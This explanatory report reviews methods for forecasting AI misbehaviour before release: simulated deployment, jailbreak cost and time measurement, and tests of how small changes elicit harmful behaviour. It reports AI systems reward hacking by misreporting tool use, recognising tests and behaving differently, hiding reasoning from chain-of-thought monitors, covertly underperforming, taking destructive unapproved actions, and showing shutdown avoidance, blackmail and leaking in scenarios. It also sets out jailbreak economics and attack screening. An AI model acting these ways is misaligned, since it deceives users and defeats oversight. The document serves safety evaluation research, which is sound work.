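In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Each case does little harm beyond misleading the user about what the model did, but the behaviour is a useful test of forecasting because it was new in GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found it in a simulated deployment of that model before its release.

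For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The measured rate was 35.2, or about one answer in 2,800, which is 21 times the prediction. The simulation also predicted a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate increased.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. Because the conversations were real, any remaining error had to come from the way the simulation ran the model. This was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they sampled answers through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Behaviours that consist of misusing a tool are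 probably especially sensitive to such differences.

Suppose a developer will not release a model that shows a given behaviour more than 10 times per 100,000 answers, and multiplies every forecast by five as a safety margin. The forecast for calculator hacking becomes 8.5 per 100,000, so the model passes, but the rate after release is 35.2, more than three times the limit.

A larger margin would have caught this case, but it could also wrongly fail more behaviours that stay below the limit. Even the fivefold margin, applied to all 20 behaviours with the same invented limit, would have passed only extremism and calculator hacking. Five behaviours actually stayed below 10 per 100,000, so the rule would have wrongly failed four of them and wrongly passed calculator hacking. A 21-fold margin would require a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000, or one answer in 200,000, which is about the lowest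 rate that OpenAI expects the method to measure. A less demanding precaution is to use the higher of the forecast and the previous model's rate. In this case, that would have been 11.0 per 100,000, which is already above the limit.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 answers when it does not treat the prompt as a test, and never when it does. A test that it recognises 99% of the time would show a rate of 1 per 100,000. In real use, if it mistook 5% of prompts for tests, the rate would be 95 per 100,000.

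Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In one, they gave a separate copy of the model whole conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests included maths problems, coding tasks and alignment tests, and were often recognisable from their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question.

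A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen, known as metagaming, in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

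In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier answers. An unreleased model would be continuing from another model's answers, and might notice the change of style. Simulations may also have fewer tool errors and unexpected file changes than real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reported that models tend to mention being tested when these occur, and suggested that this was why awareness of being tested was slightly lower in simulation than in real use. Tool failures also often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation that leaves them out may miss some misbehaviour.

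### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. Recreating all of this exactly is often impossible. Running an untested model on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test should predict, such as deleted data or leaked secrets.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model invent the tools' responses. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The second model could see what the tools had returned in the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

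They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones. Comparing these rates is the more relevant check for forecasting, because a continuation can look realistic and still contain too little misbehaviour.

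### Public data for outside evaluators

Because outside evaluators do not have ChatGPT's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

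Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either, and the graders for misalignment rely on it. Without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. An outside evaluator with early access to a model could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but would struggle to check a limit that the model only narrowly meets. The predictions may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT.

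### What the method cannot see

The method's clearest limitation is that it can miss rare behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new misbehaviour only at rates above about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000, allowing for up to ten new kinds. Graders can measure known behaviours at somewhat lower rates, but a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in the previous section's methods for estimating rare outputs.

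The sample also excludes business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat or opt out, so serious misuse could be more common in the excluded traffic than in the sample.

Like the forecasts in the previous section, replayed conversations can't represent new kinds of request or determined attackers, who adapt to the model's refusals. The GPT-5 models in the study were similar enough that changes in what people asked mattered little, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capabilities.

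The graders' reliance on the chain of thought may become a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as writing that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming on tests. So a falling rate of flagged misbehaviour could mean that the model behaves better or that its chain of thought reveals less.

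### Forecasts in published system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind since March 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave estimates for 11 types of disallowed content and described them mainly as a check for worrying deterioration. If the results had been much worse, the company would have investigated further and been more cautious, but it did not say how much worse they would have to be.

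At least one of those forecasts seems to have been wrong. The card predicted that hateful output would fall from 27 to 20 per 100,000 answers, but the later study measured a rise from 18 to 39. The starting figures differ, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable, but a difference in measurement would have to be large to explain a rise where the card predicted a fall.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation too much to compare its earlier forecasts fairly with the measured rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how good those forecasts were. Forecasts are useful as a public check only if the developer keeps the old graders running long enough to score them.

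The GPT-5.6 card compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both should cancel out. For Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the card forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI judged that the model still "meets our safety bar" but did not give a number for that bar. It released the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, at the same time without simulating their deployment.

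The same card contains a more serious forecast, of how often coding agents used inside the company would take "severity 3" actions. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. The simulation predicted that Sol would take them more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use then showed increases of similar size. In one case, Sol couldn't find the three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing the low absolute rates, and advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

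The forecast sections of these three cards give no rate that would have stopped a release. OpenAI has said that insights from the simulations informed "deployment decisions", but has not said which. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to such a rule, because it describes alignment evaluations that can block a model from wider use inside the company. The card's overview presents the simulation separately, as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol: in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour.

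## Measuring the time and money needed to get past safeguards

Forecasts from ordinary queries are too low when an attacker learns from each refusal. Testers can measure how well safeguards resist such an attacker by playing the role themselves and recording how much effort they spend before they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute counts an attack as successful only if it reliably extracts forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

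### Expert hours

The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and over 7 hours to get past the second's. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

Part of that difference arose because a vulnerability in the first system was already public. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying it, but had to develop a new attack for the second system. If nobody had published the vulnerability, the gap might have been much smaller.

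The time also varies widely between models of the same age, and between types of request to a single model. Davies, who heads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), gave approximate figures for both in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different types of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
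| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies attributes these differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards. More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so its figures measure the time or money spent on attacks that succeeded. But it warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. It also expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours.

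A newer figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. This figure does not continue the biological series because the requests were about cyber misuse. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim is hard to compare with a number of hours.

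### FAR.AI's test of four models

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures money instead and runs the same attacks against every model. Its *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, uses 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose.

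The testers built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. None of the attacks adapt to the model's replies, because adaptive attacks would have cost too much at this scale.

Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken more than 2 million conversations. The testers therefore eliminated weak attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

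1. They tried the attack on 8 goals and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried it on 24 new goals and kept it if it worked on at least half.
3. They ran it on all 72 goals and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

The table counts an attack once if it was universal in any of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
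|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's knowledge would probably succeed on the first or second attack, and so would pay less than the $58.

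FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. The paper doesn't support this, because it found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. That result fits the UK institute's finding that developers defend biology best. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, all from the expert's attacks. The later Grok 4.5 had none in biology but at least comparable numbers in the other four domains, so a developer can't assume that a fix in one domain carries over to the rest.

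### Average cost and the cost of a first success

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total of about $3,650. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. The paper's appendix therefore estimates what an attacker would spend before the first success, if they tried attacks in random order and stopped as soon as they had confirmed one:

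expected cost = price per request × requests per attack × number of attacks tried × redundancy factor

- The attacker first tries each attack on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. They test the survivors on 103 requests in total, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If a share *s* of attacks survives the first screen, the average number of requests per attack is 8 + 95*s*.
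- The number of attacks tried is the size of the pool divided by the expected number of attacks in it that would pass both tests.
- The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing distinctive in common, and increases as they become more alike.

Suppose that 10% of attacks pass the screen and one in 50 of all attacks passes both tests. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, and the attacker expects to try 50 attacks, or 875 requests. At 10 cents per request, this costs $87.50. A redundancy factor of 2 would double the cost to $175.

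By this measure, a first successful attack costs $102 to $206 against Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology is excluded because no attack succeeded there. An attacker who skips the screen and runs every attack on 103 requests pays about 5 to 11 times as much.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak, but a first success there costs $206, the most of the four domains in which attacks succeeded. A developer deciding which domain to fix first would need to know which measure it was using.

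The estimated cost of breaking safeguards also depends on the assumed attacker. The paper classes safeguards as weak if they cost less than $500 to break, moderate up to $5,000, and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who screens ($581) and strong against one who doesn't ($6,200). Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $979 when the size of the screen was varied between 1 and 30 requests. The models' ranking stayed the same at every setting FAR.AI tried, so the method is more reliable for comparing models than for setting a limit in dollars.

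### What "over $14,200" means

A test that ends without a successful attack gives only a probable lower bound on the cost of finding one. FAR.AI's formula would give an infinite cost in this case, because the expected number of successful attacks would be zero, so the paper replaces the zero with 3, following the rule of three. After 1,500 failures, the success rate is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, and an attacker should expect to try at least 500 attacks. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost $14,200.

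FAR.AI's announcement says that an attacker would probably need to spend more than this, but the figure is an expected cost, so some attackers will spend less. At a success rate of 1 in 500, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 50 attempts, at roughly a tenth of the expected cost.

Another oddity is that the estimate is $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, whether or not the attacker screens. Under the formula, screening should reduce this cost like the others. If it saved as much as it did where attacks succeeded, the lower limit for an attacker who screens would be only about $1,300 to $2,800. It seems safer to treat $14,200 as the lower limit for an attacker who doesn't screen. This affects FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold between models. The $14,200 is about 245 times Grok 4.5's average cost of $58, but only about 15 times the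 $925 that an attacker who doesn't screen would typically spend on a first success against Grok 4.5. The real gap could still be much larger, because $14,200 is a lower limit.

The bigger problem is that the limit covers only attacks like those in the pool. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, although the UK institute had found one for cyber requests in six hours. Even at an assumed $500 an hour, that expert work would cost $3,000. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 29 June. Or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have missed a weakness that experts could still find by adapting to the model's replies. The two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

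A longer search can justify a higher limit. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is more than $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's limit. The cost of a first success can't be worked out from this total unless OpenAI also reports how many jailbreaks the search found, when it found them, and how long the final version resisted after the fixes.

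### Grading errors

FAR.AI couldn't grade several hundred thousand answers by hand, so it used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, was relevant to the attacker's goal, and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. It had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

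These are the error rates after a second, blind review of the answers where the grader's label differed from the first human label. Before the review, they were 2.9% and 28.5%. Reviewing only these answers can lower the error rates but can't reveal cases in which the grader and the human made the same mistake.

The missed jailbreaks matter because an attack must reach the 75% threshold to count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score only 67%, so the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology could be partly due to grading. The results for explosives suggest that the effect is smaller. The grader missed 27% of successes there, which would limit a perfect attack to 73%, yet the testers still found universal jailbreaks. The grader probably misses a smaller share of the answers that the strongest attacks produce.

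FAR.AI argues that the grader's errors don't affect the comparison between models. However, its evidence on missed jailbreaks comes only from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers also labelled 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none was a successful jailbreak in the final labels. So nobody knows how often the grader would miss a jailbreak of the better-defended models, where the $14,200 limit matters most.

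The labels also don't show whether the answers would have worked. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much more they would help an attacker than existing tools do.

### Why a success rate at one budget misleads

The standard attack success rate does not show how many attempts each success took, and a count of attempts does not show how much computation each one used. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those of the target model and of the model that judges the answers. They plot the success rate against this total to find how much computation a 50% success rate requires. They tested the method on ten small open-weight models, using three kinds of attack and at most ten queries per request.

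The results show how an average across attacks can mislead. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the computation required rose 20-fold for the kind of attack that needed the most, but only 2.8-fold for the kind that needed the least, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model. An attacker who can choose will use the kind that needs the least computation, so the 20-fold increase provides little protection.

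The ranking of two models can also depend on the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Against one kind of attack, the original was more robust at small budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at larger ones. After ten queries, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to the safety-trained version. A developer that tested only at a small budget would have chosen the version that is weaker against a persistent attacker. Against another kind of attack, the extra training raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 67%.

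For the safety-trained model, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A developer that averaged over the categories could therefore overestimate how well the model resists requests for help with cybercrime.

If an attack doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten queries, the paper records its cost as infinite. This is another censored result, and "more than was spent in the test" would be a better description. The attack on the original Qwen3-4B has an infinite cost by this definition, although it worked on 36% of the requests.

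Computation is a useful common unit for comparing attacks, but it leaves out human labour. The runs that used the most computation took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. With so little computation needed, the main demand on an attacker would be their own time. The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters and lacked the extra classifiers that protect leading commercial models, so the exact ratios may not apply to those commercial models.

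### Hours or dollars as a release threshold

If a developer will release a model only if experts need at least 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the result will depend on which experts it hires. The UK institute's team that tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. According to OpenAI, the team also used knowledge of the system's design and tested prototypes repeatedly as OpenAI strengthened them. A less experienced team without that access would probably take longer, so the same model would be more likely to pass. A threshold in hours therefore has to specify the testers' skills, tools and access, and someone other than the developer should probably choose the testers.

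The measured time can also fall while the model stays the same. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces expert hours with computing costs, so breaking a model's safeguards might take far fewer hours but more money. A threshold that counts both time and money would be less easily distorted by this shift, but the developer would still have to repeat the test as attack tools improve.

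The time and money spent discovering a jailbreak are also a poor guide to what later users will spend once the method is public. If one person spends $14,200 finding a jailbreak and 1,000 others use it, the discovery cost averages about $14 per user. The UK institute's 10-minute result shows how quickly an expert can apply a public method, and FAR.AI estimates that someone could find the components of some of its successful attacks by searching for about 15 minutes.

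A developer that hosts its own model can limit this damage by fixing the weakness. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, applies fixes and tests again. The time between publication and an effective fix may matter as much as the time and money needed to find the jailbreak, especially for a model with many users. A release rule could therefore set a minimum for the time and money needed to find a jailbreak and a maximum for the time taken to fix it. A developer that has published the model's weights can't promise to meet that maximum.

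An attacker can also switch to another company's model. FAR.AI argues that security across the industry depends on the least secure model an attacker can reach. If two models are equally able to help with a weapon and one costs $58 to jailbreak, making the other more expensive to jailbreak won't stop an attacker who tries both. A high threshold is more useful for a model if no weakly protected model can match its dangerous abilities. The UK institute calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen other defences before the ability becomes cheap and widely available.

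None of these measurements shows how many hours or dollars an attack must require for a model to be safe enough to release. That depends on who might attack and how much harm they could do if they succeeded, and estimating this requires a risk model.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, proposes that no known or easily discovered combination of the attacks it lists should reliably get operational help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. This threshold doesn't specify an amount of time or money. Developers must use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" to meet it. FAR.AI treats even one universal jailbreak in these domains as a sign that the safeguards need improvement. By that criterion, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro need improvement.

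FAR.AI accepts that passing its tests doesn't show that a model is secure. It defends the standard as a minimum, since failing shows that a model is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block with publicly described defences. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

A successful attack on a model's safeguards proves much more than a failed one. Grading errors are also less of a problem when a model fails the test, since the grader rarely counts harmless answers as jailbreaks. A failure therefore gives the developer a strong reason to delay or restrict the release. A model that passes still needs tests with attacks that adapt to its defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations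 had reported almost no successful attacks.

The standard depends on what other developers already do, so meeting it is weak evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 75% cutoff also excludes some useful attacks. One that works on 70% of requests is not universal by FAR.AI's definition, but could be enough for someone who needs only a few answers. Developers might also train their models against the listed components without making the models much better at resisting new attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help, but a model that passes one version may fail the next.

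## Testing how small a change brings a behaviour out

A model can start to misbehave after a small change that nobody intended as an attack, such as a business adding a line to the system prompt or an agent inheriting a log of bad decisions from another program. Measures of an attacker's time and money don't cover these cases. Testers can study them by deliberately changing what the model reads (its context), its internal signals (activations) or its weights, and recording the smallest change that brings the behaviour out.

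### One added sentence

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model reads a history of three harmful actions, such as a student buying a leaked exam paper and revising from it, and then chooses one of four next steps. Two are safe, such as stopping and telling someone in authority, and two continue or worsen the harm. Each model went through the scenarios twice, the second time with one sentence added to the system prompt telling it to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. The table shows how often eight of the models chose an unsafe step.

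| Model | Harmful history only | Harmful history and added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Six of these models never chose an unsafe step until the sentence was added, when their rates of doing so ranged from 14% to 98%. A developer who had tested them only without the sentence could not have told the most sensitive model from the least sensitive.

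A rate near zero can hide this kind of sensitivity because it is an average over contexts. Suppose model A misbehaves in 95% of conversations that contain a certain combination of history and instructions, and never otherwise. If one conversation in 100,000 contains that combination, A's overall rate is about 1 in 100,000. Model B misbehaves at random in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, regardless of context. A simulated deployment would give both models about the same rate.

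The two models would behave very differently after release. If a business builds a product whose standing instructions and stored history happen to contain the combination, A misbehaves in 95% of that product's conversations, while B still does so in 1 of 100,000. Anyone who can insert text into A's context can produce the same result on purpose. A's overall rate can also rise without any change to the model. If the combination starts to appear in one conversation in 1,000, the rate becomes 95 per 100,000. A behaviour with a low measured rate is rare in the contexts tested, but it may still be easy to elicit.

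The jump from 0% to over 90% may reflect only a small change in the models' probabilities. Rodríguez Salgado had each model give its single most likely answer, once per scenario. If an unsafe step had a 45% chance in every scenario and a safe one had 50%, the model would score 0%. Raising the unsafe step's chance to 55% would take the score to 100%. Sampling many answers per scenario, as Angell and colleagues did with harmful questions, would show how far the probabilities moved. Rodríguez Salgado also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and had them only name an action, without carrying it out.

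The scores may not be very stable either. Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe step in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but only about 70% in a later one, although both seem to have used three harmful actions and the same sentence. Rodríguez Salgado thinks this shows that the model responds more gradually than Sonnet 4.6. It could equally mean that results vary a lot between runs, in which case a release limit would need a wide margin.

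### Combinations of changes

The added sentence had little effect by itself. When the history contained only safe actions, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe step in more than 8% of scenarios. The four leading models in the table behaved well with the harmful history alone and with the sentence alone, but not with both. Testers who changed one thing at a time would have missed the problem. Testing combinations soon requires many more tests, because 20 features of a context form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

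Rodríguez Salgado also varied the number of harmful actions in the history while keeping the sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% unsafe choices with no harmful actions to 100% with one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% with one and reached 76% with two. Counting the harmful actions needed separates Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.5, which looked almost the same in the table. For agents, a developer could also require its monitoring to catch harmful actions before enough of them build up in the history for the model to continue the pattern.

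One could object that the models were only following their instructions. Businesses need models that obey the system prompt, but training a model to obey useful instructions also makes it easier to misdirect. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added short endings to prompts for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and had another model label answers that showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving people or self-replicating. In the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, 82% of answers showed such behaviour when the ending favoured it, and 3% when the ending forbade it. In the version without that training, the figures were 60% and 25%.

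This sensitivity makes the behaviour easy for a developer to suppress but also easy for other people to bring out. A developer that hosts the model can add its own instructions and screen those of its customers. But once it has published the weights, anyone can remove the protective instructions. A release test should therefore record who can make each change as well as how small it is. Hoscilowicz compares two opposed endings, so the results show how widely the behaviour can vary but not how close ordinary use is to the bad extreme.

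Some models are harder to influence. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum post about simulated scenarios in which an agent could do serious harm, reports that some models misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs in every condition, even when told that no human would review their actions. But a small Qwen model in the same post never resorted to blackmail and still leaked secrets in 49% of runs of another scenario, so resistance in one scenario is weak evidence of resistance in another. These figures need confirmation because a forum post is weaker evidence than a full paper.

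### Prompts that an ordinary user might write

The size of an edit is a poor measure of how likely it is to happen. A string of meaningless symbols may be a tiny change to a prompt, but no ordinary user would type it. Thousands of people could send a message about a bad week at work, though it may share no words with anything in the test set.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searches for such ordinary prompts automatically. For its project *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (summarised in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*), Transluce trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a behaviour described in plain language, and tried them on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led a model to encourage self-harm.

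Training such an agent is difficult when the behaviour is very rare, because nearly all of its prompts fail and the failures do not show which prompts came closest. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explained that the lab deals with this by sampling answers from a separate model and using them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target model is to show the behaviour. The lab can then give the agent some reward for a prompt that raises the chance from one in a billion to one in a million, even though the behaviour would almost never appear in a test of ordinary size. Transluce has also begun to vary the features of a scenario systematically to find out which ones the behaviour depends on.

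Transluce's *WeirdChat* (July 2026) catalogues over 1,300 behavioural patterns elicited from open-weight models, ranging from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Transluce observes that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve, and often appear only after many people use a model.

For a release decision, these searches complement a simulated deployment. A search shows that an ordinary-looking prompt can bring a behaviour out, but not how many users would write that prompt, because the agent looks for successes. A developer could look in real traffic for messages similar to the prompts the search finds and test the new model on them. If there are many such messages, the behaviour deserves attention even if the simulation has not yet recorded a case.

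### Steering the internal state

Testers with access to a model's activations can try to bring a behaviour out without finding the right prompt. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, ***h***. Steering changes this list directly:

1. The testers collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.
2. They average the activations for each group at one layer and subtract one average from the other. The difference, ***v***, is the direction associated with the behaviour.
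3. While the model answers a new prompt, they replace ***h*** with ***h*** + α***v***. The number α is the steering strength.

The smallest α that produces the behaviour in, say, half of the answers could measure how far the model is from showing it. If a small α is enough, some untested circumstance might shift the model just as much.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out the effect of the steering strength α in a simplified language model. Its equations imply that steering multiplies the odds of one word against another by *e*^(α*m*), where *m* is how much more strongly the first word is associated with the target concept. Suppose that *m* is the same for every word that expresses the behaviour, compared with every other word. A behaviour with a small probability *p* without steering then reaches a probability of one half at a strength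 of about log(1/*p*)/*m*. With *m* = 7, a behaviour with an unsteered probability of one in a thousand needs a strength of about 1, and one with a probability of one in a million needs about 2.

A thousandfold difference in probability therefore corresponds to a twofold difference in steering strength, so a developer that chose a limit by eye could easily treat the two behaviours as similar. Even if the behaviour is equally rare in two models, they can need different strengths only because *m* differs. In this simplified setting, the strength adds no information about risk beyond *p* and *m*. It could be more informative in real models, where later layers transform the change in complicated ways, but experiments would have to show this.

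The theory also predicts that the probability of most individual words rises with the strength α, peaks and then falls, and that the peak's position depends on the prompt. Testers would therefore have to try many strengths on many prompts, and a single value of α cannot describe a model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models.

### What a steering distance leaves uncertain

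*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) uses the phrase "behavioral accessibility" in a study of steering models towards a harmless behaviour, explaining things by analogy. The study compares seven models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Xu could extract a direction for analogies from every model, but steering with it had very different effects. On a scale from 1 to 5 that combines analogy quality, fluency and relevance, Google's Gemma-2 models reached at most 1.9 when steered before this training, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 after it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 3.05 before and 3.14 after. Xu attributes Qwen-2.5's similar scores to its early training, which already included examples of instructions, and describes the differences between models as a gradient.

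If dangerous behaviours work in the same way, a direction could exist inside a model but have no effect until further training connects it to the output. A steering test before that training would be falsely reassuring. Xu's results support this only weakly, because the untrained Gemma-2 models answer almost any instruction poorly and would score badly whatever the direction did. Xu acknowledges this problem and that the pattern may not extend beyond analogies.

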